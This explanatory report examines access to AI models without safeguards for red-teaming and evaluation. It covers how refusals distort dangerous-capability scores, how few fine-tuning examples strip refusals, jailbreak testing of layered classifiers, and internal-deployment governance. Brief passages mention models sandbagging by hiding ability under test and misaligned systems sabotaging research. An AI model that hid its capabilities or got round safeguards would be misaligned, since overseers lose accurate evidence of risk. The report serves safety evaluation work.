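# Access to AI models without safeguards for red-teaming, evaluation and alignment research

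## What is a model without safeguards, and why would a rule that starts at the end of training affect research on it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The companies that build them add safeguards, which are measures that stop or limit harmful use or behaviour. A company may train its model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, filter what users type and what the model returns, check who its customers are, and monitor their accounts for signs of abuse. Researchers who measure dangerous capabilities, test safeguards or study how models come to behave as they do often need a version without some of these measures, called an unmitigated model. The term is ambiguous unless the missing safeguards are specified, because it covers several quite different kinds of model.

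Rules for ordinary products mostly take effect when the product reaches the public. But frontier AI companies use their newest models themselves for weeks or months before release, and a number of researchers have argued that controls should begin earlier. The strictest version of this idea would require safeguards from the moment training ends, before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model. Much of the testing also happens between the end of training and release, and some of it requires models without safeguards, which such a rule would seem to prohibit.

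### Safeguards from pretraining to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well across a vast body of writing. The result is a base model, which has broad capabilities but, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), no built-in safety protocols, so it may produce harmful text or fail to follow an instruction. The Forum, an association of companies that develop frontier models, sorts safeguards into five kinds. Developers can apply the first, capability limitation, during pretraining. They try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, chiefly by filtering documents on subjects such as weapons development out of the training data. The Forum acknowledges that this has limits, because the biology that helps with vaccines also helps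 with pathogens, a model can combine harmless-looking parts into a dangerous ability, and a user can put the missing knowledge back through the prompt or further training.

The next stage is post-training, which includes behavioural alignment. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. They also have people, or other AI models applying written principles, rate competing answers, and then use reinforcement learning to push the model toward the preferred ones. This stage includes refusal training, the safeguard that the public meets most often, such as when a chatbot declines to explain how to build a bomb. The Frontier Model Forum notes that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities in place. This matters for research because a model that refuses to explain something may still be able to explain it.

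The other safeguards are outside the weights. For detection and intervention, developers mostly rely on classifiers, which are separate filters that check prompts or outputs for harmful content. A classifier can block an answer, end the session or pass the exchange to a human reviewer. A linear probe takes less compute and checks the model's intermediate values, computed as it produces an answer, for patterns associated with harmful content or deception. Access control covers identity checks, tiers of access and staged release. It also covers limits on what the model itself can access, such as running it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with restricted network access. The Forum's last kind of safeguard is helping outsiders, for example by sharing information about threats with governments, and has little bearing on who may test what.

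System prompts also belong on this list, though they don't fit neatly into any of the five kinds. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. In July 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested Claude Opus 5 and found that it handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt than through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt. Anthropic found the same kind of improvement with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Two ordinary customers can therefore use the same model with different numbers of safeguards, without either of them having the kind of unmitigated model that would concern a regulator.

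### Four versions under one name

A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is the base model, and later ones may have had some or nearly all of their refusal training. Checkpoints lack full safeguards because their training is unfinished. They help evaluators track how a capability grows, and Anthropic bases its judgements of dangerous capability partly on trends across checkpoints. However, base models are hard to test because a poor answer may only mean that the model did not follow the question.

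A helpful-only model follows instructions well and has no training to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the developer's tests of the model, describes the helpful-only version as having "harmlessness safeguards removed". The lack of safeguards makes such a model useful to both testers and wrongdoers. The version tested need not match the released product exactly. Because expert red-teaming and uplift trials (experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task) take time, Anthropic ran both on a helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot. It relied on automated tests to establish that this version's risk-relevant capabilities were comparable to those of the final model.

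A model in a classifier-off configuration is the ordinary trained model without its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the clearest example, since both names refer to the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has extra classifiers for topics including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When its cybersecurity classifiers detect such use, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted partners that defend critical software. Mythos 5 still went through the full post-training, although Anthropic in places describes it as being "without safeguards", and the same document treats a helpful-only version as a separate test subject. Test results for Mythos 5 and the helpful-only version will differ wherever refusals come into play.

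The fourth version is a released model from which someone, usually outside the company, has removed the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples can rapidly undo a model's alignment, sometimes with only dozens of question-and-answer pairs. Anyone with the weights can do this, whether the developer published them or someone stole them. Once the weights run on another party's machines, the developer's classifiers, account checks and monitoring no longer apply either. If a customer instead does the further training through the developer's own service, the developer can keep its filters running and screen the training data.

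| Version | What it lacks | What whoever runs it can still apply |
|---|---|---|
| Base model or training checkpoint | All refusal training, or the part still to come | Classifiers, account checks, monitoring, sandbox |
| Helpful-only model | Refusal training | Classifiers, system prompt, account checks, monitoring, sandbox |
| Classifier-off configuration | Some or all classifiers | Refusal training (already in the weights), system prompt, account checks, monitoring, sandbox |
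| Released model with refusals removed | Refusal training; outside the developer's systems, all of the developer's other safeguards too | Whatever the new operator chooses to add |

### Internal deployment and the push for an earlier start

The case for requiring safeguards earlier rests on how companies use models before releasing them to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development, in which a tool exists but is not yet in operation. Their account includes helpful-only models, which they write that frontier companies often use for research and development, where an unrestricted model is more useful.

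*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internal deployment more narrowly. It counts only models that perform privileged tasks, meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data, evaluating other models or doing safety research. Under this definition, a model that runs evaluations is internally deployed, but a helpful-only model that testers merely evaluate may not be.

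The length of this period varies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For GPT-5 they can confirm only three weeks of outside testing before release, though they say the internal phase may have lasted longer. Anthropic staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April. During this period a company may have a system more capable than anything on the market and connect it to its own code and training infrastructure, while outsiders see very little. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call these systems a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage.

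Stix and colleagues had examined the governance of internal deployment in an April 2025 primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They found that such governance appeared to be absent, and they focused on two dangers: a misaligned system (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) operating in the company's own research pipeline, and a concentration of power that nobody outside the company detects or constrains. Later work citing the primer includes *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

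A few months before Stix and colleagues, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, objected to the practice of testing a model only ahead of its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) names three risks that such testing misses: thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue unintended goals while the company trains or uses it. At a minimum, METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

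A company can stop the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from the public or no longer using it in-house, but it cannot undo training in the same way. METR points out that once the weights exist, they could be stolen even if no one ever sends the model a prompt. If the danger begins with the weights, it seems natural for controls to begin when the weights are complete. This is the rationale for a rule that starts at the end of training, although METR does not propose one. It asks for security for the weights at that stage, along with monitoring and earlier tests.

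Other proposals and practices apply to internal use. Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report, with an argument for why the model is safe to deploy, whenever it deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview, its first of the kind, before opening an early version to widespread internal use. The company wanted assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with internal infrastructure. A rule that starts at the end of training would apply one step earlier than either.

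It is hard to say when training ends. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems change continuously. Companies fine-tune them on their own data and connect them to other systems, and no release date forces a stable version. If training ends with pretraining, the rule would require refusals from a base model before the developer could train it to refuse. If training ends with the last adjustment, a company that keeps adjusting its model may never reach that point. A workable rule would probably have to name an event that an outsider could verify, such as the first use of a given snapshot by anyone outside the team that trained it.

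### What the rule would forbid if read literally

Suppose a legislature required every safeguard to be in place once training ends. An ordinary model would comply, since it learns to refuse during training and the company could attach the classifiers the same day. But a helpful-only model by definition lacks refusals, so it would break the rule as soon as its training ended. Running a model with its classifiers off would also be unlawful, as would an experiment in which a developer strips the refusals from its own finished model to learn how easily they come off. The rule might not cover checkpoints while training continued, but that would leave testers with the versions least like the final product.

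Restricting research on models without safeguards would reduce the evidence that advocates of earlier controls want, because refusals distort test results. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on autonomous influence campaigns, the helpful-only version remained well below the capability needed to run an operation on its own, while the fully trained model refused. Nobody could have told from the refusal alone whether the model was incapable or unwilling. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of company frameworks, lists as a shared element the intention to evaluate models in ways that do not underestimate their full capabilities, with tests during training and before and after deployment.

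A regulator might not read the rule so literally, but testers could hardly count on that, because advocates of internal controls worry about helpful-only models, among other systems. Delaney and colleagues include a system in their risk reports if it poses a higher risk than anything the developer has released, and they give a helpful-only model as an example of a system with fewer safety features. They also hold that such variants substantially increase the potential for misuse by insiders. A research exemption would have to be explicit and address the concern about insider misuse.

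### Safeguards inside the model and safeguards around it

Distinguishing two kinds of safeguard eases the conflict. Some are inside the model and shape what it will and will not answer, chiefly through refusal training. Others are around the model and control who may use it, where it runs and how it is monitored. A tester who needs to know what a model can do needs the refusals removed. She usually doesn't need anonymity or an open internet connection, and she can work without a copy of the weights on her own laptop. A research exemption can therefore lift the safeguards inside the model and keep those around it.

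The Frontier Model Forum describes one such arrangement, in which a developer might give safety researchers a version of a model with reduced refusal training. The developer would admit only verified and authorised users, require good security practice, and monitor for odd patterns such as logins from unexpected places. Anthropic similarly controls who may have an exemption from Mythos Preview's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

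Classifiers fall on both sides of this division. They sit outside the weights, but a classifier that blocks answers obstructs a tester just as a refusal does. A developer can turn off the blocking and still use the same classifier to flag exchanges for a human reviewer. It is therefore worth asking any developer that offers a "classifier-off" configuration whether the classifiers are off entirely or just no longer block answers.

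How much protection is lost by removing a model's refusals depends on the threat. Refusals add little protection against theft, since a thief can train them away with a few dozen examples. Stealing a helpful-only model instead of an ordinary one mainly saves the thief that effort. For this threat, the end-of-training argument supports strong security for the weights far better than it supports a ban on versions without refusals. Refusals do obstruct a malicious employee who can send prompts to a model but cannot alter it. A helpful-only model removes that obstacle, so protection against such an insider depends entirely on access lists, logs and the sandbox.

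The Frontier Model Forum warns that one of these outer safeguards, detailed monitoring, may be the wrong choice where users work with sensitive or classified information, and suggests privacy-preserving access controls instead. A government institute that tests a model against classified knowledge of weapons might then need less monitoring as well as a model without refusals, and would have to compensate by restricting more tightly who has access.

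## How far do safeguards distort the measurement of dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation usually consists of a set of tasks and a grader, which may be a person, an answer key or another model with a marking scheme. The grader looks for a correct answer, so a refusal scores zero, just as a wrong answer does. The final percentage therefore does not distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

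Safeguards can completely hide a dangerous capability from a test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested the larger of its two gpt-oss models before releasing their weights for anyone to download in August 2025. One test consisted of long-form questions on the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score about 20%. The model trained for release scored 0 because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above the experts.

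On other tests of the same model, refusals made almost no difference. Most of OpenAI's biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol, and the model seldom refused them. It never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so those scores needed no correction. The distortion therefore depends heavily on how openly a test asks for something harmful, and it is most likely to affect the tests that come closest to the real danger.

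Developers want to correct for refusals because their safety thresholds concern ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, under the company's framework for severe risks, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The definition does not depend on whether the model would agree to do this for an ordinary customer, because refusals may fail. Attackers can find prompts that get around them (jailbreaks), abuse a service that lets customers train the model further, or steal the weights. A company deciding how heavily to guard its weights therefore wants an upper bound on what the model could do for a thief.

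### An invented example

In a hypothetical test, a developer gives a model 100 tasks. The model could solve 60 if it tried them all, but it refuses 50 and attempts the other 50.

| Tasks (invented figures) | Number | Solved in the test | Could have solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Refused | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 60 |

Suppose a model could solve 60 of 100 tasks without safeguards. With safeguards, it refuses 50 tasks and solves 20 of the rest, for a raw score of 20%. A careful evaluator might exclude refusals and report the score on attempted tasks, which is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If the developer has promised stronger protections for any model that reaches 50%, both measured scores would wrongly place this model below the threshold.

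Let *n* be the number of tasks, *s* the number solved, *r* the number refused, and *q* the share of refused tasks that the model could have solved. The true score is (*s* + *qr*)/*n*. The raw score is correct only if *q* is zero. The score on attempted tasks is correct only if *q* equals the success rate on those tasks. It would if the model refused at random, but in the example the success rate is 40% and *q* is 80%. The evaluator cannot work out *q* from the results, because the model refused the tasks needed to measure it.

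Models refuse by subject, and some subjects are easier for them than others, so a score on attempted tasks alone can be too low or too high. The gpt-oss results roughly match the example, in which the score is too low. The model could beat experts on the long-form questions it had refused, but it stayed below them on debugging laboratory protocols, which it mostly did attempt, even after extra training. If the invented model could have solved only 10 of the 50 refused tasks, its true score would be 30%, and the 40% on attempted tasks would be too high.

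An evaluator who knows nothing about *q* can still bound the true score, which is 20% if *q* is zero and 70% if *q* is one. That range is enough to show that the model is below a 75% threshold, but not whether it is below a 50% threshold. A developer forbidden to run a version without refusals would often be left with an interval like this one, and the interval widens as refusal training improves.

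OpenAI reports the top of the interval. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's September 2026 model, quotes the company's explanation that it uses probes to identify refusals and counts them as successes, to obtain a "conservative upper bound on performance". This method is cautious and needs no special version of the model, but it makes scores hard to compare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an older model had the same true ability of 60% but refused only 10 tasks, of which it could have solved 8. It would have solved 52 tasks, and its reported upper bound would be 62%. The newer model's would be 70%, eight points higher, even though the two models are equally capable. The commentary treats the few large jumps in Astra's biology results as likely artefacts of this adjustment.

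The method also depends on recognising refusals. OpenAI trains its models to "safely complete" some requests by giving a partial or general answer instead of refusing outright. If the probes miss such an answer, it counts as an ordinary failure, and the result is no longer an upper bound.

### The case for reporting both sets of results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company should test its model with and without safeguards, which the paper calls mitigations, and publish both results. Tests without safeguards estimate the harm someone with unrestricted access could do, while tests with safeguards give only a lower bound on the harm someone could do with the product as sold, because nobody can try every jailbreak in advance.

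Bowen and colleagues mainly argue that test results for dangerous capabilities and for refusals together support decisions that neither supports alone. A model with dangerous capabilities and reliable refusals may be fit for sale through an API if the company protects the weights and is careful about letting customers retrain it. If the same model refuses unreliably, they want stronger safeguards before any deployment. A model without dangerous capabilities may be safe to release even if it complies with every request, but its weak refusals are a warning about the next model, which may be more capable and trained in the same way. The refusal rate alone does not show whether a model that complies has dangerous capabilities.

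A March 2025 survey of company reports found few that allowed a comparison of results with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on its o1 model came closest, with detailed results before and after safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but did not define how low or report results for the same dangers with safeguards on. Google reported results only for the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and noted that refusals had become more frequent without giving a rate. Meta gave one sentence on chemical and biological risk for Llama 3.1. Its cybersecurity report described some models as running "without guardrails", yet those models kept refusing. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model had no safety evaluation, and Alibaba's on Qwen-2 had a cursory one. Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Safety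 Institute, mostly tested versions with safeguards, possibly because they could not get others.

The survey is dated because all of these models have successors. Its finding on Google applies to Gemini 1.5, not to Google's current reports.

Bowen and colleagues also tried the comparison themselves. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test relevant knowledge but look so harmless that models almost never refuse them. GPT-4o and o1 answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. The researchers then had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests that an attacker might type, and kept the 39 that a safety filter judged unsafe. GPT-4o complied with half of these, and the other three models with 10–15%.

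If 60% accuracy is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before anyone deploys it, while o1, with the same knowledge, could be sold through an API with good security. If the limit is 80%, all four models fall below it, and GPT-4o's compliance is only a future concern. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a plain-language summary, calls the thresholds arbitrary. The evidence is also thin, because a compliance rate of 10–15% on 39 questions amounts to only four to six answers, and choosing the right option about a chemical is very different from helping someone make it. The exercise shows how the reasoning would work, but not how dangerous any of the four models was.

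Bowen and colleagues discuss the objection that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. On this view, a company need not measure refusals if its model cannot do the harmful thing, or hidden abilities if its model reliably refuses. They reply that evaluations should also inform strategy, by showing whether safeguards will be ready for more capable models and how bad a failure would be. This reply is much more convincing against a company that relies on refusals alone, because that company does not know how much harm its model could do if someone stole it. A company that has shown that its model is incapable of harm would learn something about future risk from measuring refusals, but little about current risk.

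They also concede that testing can create a new and more dangerous model for someone to steal, and they propose restricted access and good security in response. This amounts to lifting the safeguards inside the model while keeping those around it. Developers often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so a finished model without refusals may never have existed, and the company has to make one for the test. An exemption covering only the versions a company produces on the way to its product would therefore miss many of the ones that testers need.

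### What the 2026 system cards disclose

Anthropic used only automated tests for biology when it evaluated Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It ran them on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and published the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's ceiling. With this method, one version's refusals don't lower the result if another version answered. But it also hides the effect of refusals, because readers can't tell which version achieved the highest score or how far behind the others were.

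On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.802, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. If refusals had lowered the score slightly, it could have fallen below that threshold.

In September, Anthropic was more open about the problem for Claude Mythos 5.1. It wrote that expert red-teaming, uplift trials and the automated tests for known weapons were "prone to refusal-based underperformance", so it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Like Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 runs with fewer classifiers but keeps its refusal training, which was still strong enough to make the biology results unreliable. Turning off classifiers was therefore not an adequate substitute for using a helpful-only model in these tests.

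The card is also inconsistent about which snapshots Anthropic tested. In the summary, Anthropic attributes all the evaluations in the chapter on severe risks to the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it describes testing several snapshots, including the earlier helpful-only one. The more detailed account is probably accurate, but a regulator that relied on the summary would misunderstand where the evidence came from.

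Anthropic ran one group of biology tests only on the final version of the model. These tests concern the more serious threshold, for help with novel weapons. The model must design RNA sequences and predict whether altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble. Anthropic does not list these tests among those that suffer from refusals, presumably because the tasks look like ordinary biotechnology. Harmless-looking tasks are therefore one way to measure a finished model without removing its safeguards. However, inferring dangerous ability from the results takes more steps, and Anthropic describes them as an early indicator of that ability, necessary but not sufficient.

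The system cards give outsiders little information for calculating the gap between a helpful-only version and a released one. In a test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The helpful-only version of Opus 5 had fallen well short of that range. Anthropic called the Mythos 5.1 result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and uses simulated targets instead of people. A tester with access only to a version that refused would have missed this possible threshold crossing.

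Besides counting refusals as successes, OpenAI has given outside testers versions of its models with fewer safeguards. Before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, tested it with OpenAI's biology filters disabled. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the launch candidate beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and a "railfree" variant set the record on a test of evading the checks that DNA synthesis companies run on orders.

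The phrase "without safeguards" needs careful reading for OpenAI's tests, as it does for Anthropic's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company tested harmful requests without system-level safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. The model still had its refusal training, which was what the tests were meant to measure. The resulting scores therefore measure one layer of protection, not capability.

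Developers can also check for refusals afterwards. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. The company drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous capability evaluations of two partly trained snapshots, plus the final snapshot and a helpful-only one. Another Claude model then graded each transcript for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Developers could publish a refusal rate for each test with very little effort, which would let readers calculate an interval like the one in the invented example. These rates would not reveal a model that recognises a test and hides its ability without any sign of this in the transcript.

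### Getting around refusals by prompting

Testers who cannot get a helpful-only model need a substitute. The easiest is to look for prompts that the finished model will answer. A success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't, since a more skilful or patient attacker might have found a prompt that worked. Prompting therefore gives a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and how close that bound is to the truth depends on the tester's skill as well as on the model.

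Safeguards make it harder to compare models' dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues worked around the refusals of rival open-weight models but gave their own model a full course of retraining. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst case. For OpenAI's o3, which they could alter, they used a helpful-only version as an upper-bound proxy for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the model or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The choice suggests that OpenAI trusts a helpful-only model much more than a collection of jailbreaks, at least where refusals are common. In the cybersecurity tests, where o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, the researchers used the ordinary product.

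Eliciting a model's abilities by prompting also gets harder as safeguards improve. A tester who could elicit most of an older model's abilities may get very little from a newer one, and would then report falling scores while the danger from stolen weights was rising.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues did more than remove the model's refusals. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it a good deal further. They then did what that attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training methods. One version, trained only to stop refusing, refused almost nothing and kept its ability on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other versions also had specialist training, one with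 web access and biology data and another with hacking exercises.

In biology, the model's scores rose substantially, mostly because it stopped refusing and made better use of the web. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks, and led by one point on the exception. On tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model, with web access.

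In cybersecurity, by contrast, specialist training improved the results on professional-level exercises by less than the margin of error, and the other methods the researchers tried added no more than four percentage points. On the hardest tests, which simulate a whole network, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The transcripts showed a model managing its time badly, struggling with its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, so its low scores seem to reflect a lack of skill rather than the effect of safeguards.

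OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the model to the High level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Retraining a model to bring out its dangerous capabilities is the best substitute a developer has for a true upper bound on them. For open-weight models, it is arguably better than a helpful-only test, because real attackers can retrain the model too. But each result shows only the level that one team reached with one budget, so the maximum may be higher. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why it might be: their training data were small and patchy, their tools were basic, and an attacker might restore the knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out before training. They found some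 evidence against the last. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Once the researchers had trained the refusals out of o4-mini too, the two models did about equally well on biology.

The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because the company cannot recall the weights and people may invent new tools and training methods. The researchers could test only those available in mid-2025. This matters less for a closed model that runs on the company's own machines, since the company can repeat the exercise and change its safeguards, but it matters just as much if the model is stolen.

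Outsiders generally cannot use this method because it requires either the model's weights or a permissive fine-tuning service, and a budget few institutes have. An end-of-training rule without an exemption would prevent developers from using it too.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Researchers outside the companies often study open-weight models with their refusals removed. They can do this without anyone's permission and publish everything they find. Bowen and colleagues did so on a small scale with Llama-3 models. Versions trained to be helpful-only refused far less and kept their accuracy on multiple-choice chemistry questions. This supports the assumption, essential to the practice, that a developer can remove refusals without badly damaging the model's knowledge.

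Stand-ins are good for this sort of question about methods. They also show what anyone can already obtain, which OpenAI used as its baseline for judging gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and it concluded that the release would add little. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer compares its model only with the last release, open models can reach a dangerous level through a series of small increases, without any one release looking like a large change.

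Tests on a stand-in cannot bound the abilities of a different, more capable model. Even after its specialist training, gpt-oss generally remained behind o3, and no amount of work on gpt-oss would have shown how large the gap was. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new frontier model has crossed a threshold has to test that model.

### When the helpful-only score is the wrong one

A helpful-only score measures what a model can do if its refusals fail. When they hold, it overstates the risk from the product. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for it. As long as that remains true, the underlying model's abilities are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer can extract. A newspaper that reported the helpful-only result as a description of the public product would mislead its readers. A regulator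 that banned the product because of that result would also be making a mistake if it hadn't checked how well the safeguards work, which takes separate tests. If the model were stolen, the helpful-only score would be a much better estimate of the risk, though a capable thief might improve on it.

When a developer publishes the highest score from several snapshots of a model, it can also exaggerate the model's capabilities, because it selects partly for luck. Small differences in these tests are often not meaningful. When Anthropic updated its version of a virology test in 2026, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. This reversed their order, but the company did not consider the changes meaningful. Publishing the highest score is reasonable for estimating a ceiling, but it may be part of the reason a score is just above a threshold.

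Tests of a helpful-only model can also understate dangerous capabilities. The training that produces such a model can change more than its willingness to comply with requests. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. The experts who worked with that version also complained of over-optimistic plans, invented figures and few new ideas. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model, but acknowledged that they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only one.

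The system card gives that admission too little attention. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for novel weapons partly because the model showed weak ideas, poor judgement and poor calibration. If these faults are worse in the helpful-only version than in the model trained for release, the tests understated the danger on points Anthropic relied on for its decision. The effect may well be small, and Anthropic already held its judgement with some uncertainty. But the usual argument for helpful-only testing is that it errs on the safe side, and in this case it may not have done so.

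Removing refusals also doesn't fix other behaviors that can make a model underperform. When Anthropic asked an early snapshot of Opus 5 to design 30 proteins in a 24-hour campaign, one attempt produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none, because the model got stuck checking its own work. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, though the two models had scored about the same on the automated biology tests. Better instructions or tools might fix this problem, in which case Opus 5 was more capable than the campaign suggested. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who know these systems well.

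A developer can look for damage from the extra training by giving the helpful-only version and the final model the same harmless tasks. OpenAI did this with GPQA, and Bowen and colleagues did something similar with their chemistry questions. Similar scores suggest that the training did little damage to the model's knowledge, but they are weaker evidence about its judgement. A model can keep all its knowledge of chemistry and still become worse at telling an expert that a plan will not work.

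## Why does testing the safeguards require switching some of them off?

Developers usually use several safeguards at once. Against cyber misuse of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relies on the model's own refusals, on classifiers that act during a conversation, and on offline detection, which looks for abuse afterwards. For GPT-5.5, according to its April 2026 system card, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model examines the answer and blocks it if the risk is high. A human may review accounts that set off these monitors too often, and those accounts may lose access.

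A harmful request succeeds only if it gets past every safeguard that could block it. Testing the finished product therefore measures the safeguards together. A good result may mean that every safeguard is strong, or that one strong safeguard makes up for several weak ones.

### An invented example with two layers

Suppose a tester has 1,000 harmful requests. Refusal training alone would stop 90% of them, leaving 100, and a classifier alone would stop 95%, leaving 50. If their failures are independent, the classifier misses 5% of the 100 requests that the model answers, so five get through. If all 50 requests that the classifier misses are among those 100, all 50 get through, and the refusal training adds no protection beyond the classifier's.

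Most real cases probably lie between these two. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the layers fail on shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets through both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With failure rates of 10% and 5%, a correlation of only 0.3 raises the result from 0.5% to about 2.5%.

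Now suppose someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the refusals entirely. All 1,000 requests reach the classifier and 50 get through. That is 5%, ten times the 0.5% that the developer measured for the whole product. The developer could not have worked out the 5% from the original result, because very different combinations of refusal and classifier failure rates also give 0.5%.

| Refusal training stops (invented) | Classifier stops (invented) | Gets through both, if failures are independent | Gets through once refusals fail |
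|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 90% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |

Counting the classifier's interventions during the product test doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that reads outputs has nothing harmful to judge when the model refuses. The tester sees only how it handles the 100 requests that the model answered. If the failures overlap completely, the classifier misses 50 of those 100 and looks half as good as it is. To learn in advance how it would handle all 1,000, the tester has to run it on the outputs of a model that does not refuse. A classifier that reads only prompts is easier to test, since a developer can run it on a list of requests without running the model.

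The more requests a model refuses, the harder it is to test the output classifier, because fewer answers reach it. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If nothing else blocked them, 100 such requests would produce 41 answers from Sol for the classifier to check, but only eight or nine from Astra.

### How real layers fail together

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model, and used an automated search to find wordings that would make it comply with 100 harmful requests. Without the added safeguards, 74% of the attacks succeeded. One classifier cut this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. All seven together cut it to 2%, and almost all of that reduction came from the one classifier.

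The researchers then removed that classifier and compared two estimates of how many requests would get through the remaining six layers. When each layer was tested separately, 47% of requests had defeated all six, but 57% got through when the researchers attacked the layers as a single system. Separate tests therefore made the combination look more secure than it was, so a developer needs to attack the whole system as well as its parts.

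Much of the overlap arose because some harmful answers were easier to get out of the model than others, regardless of how the safeguards were designed. Allowing for this removed 71% of the association between failures of the six weaker layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts on the model without the added safeguards as a control. Two of their filters blocked none of 800 attack prompts, so their failures matched perfectly. Without the control, this might have been mistaken for a shared blind spot.

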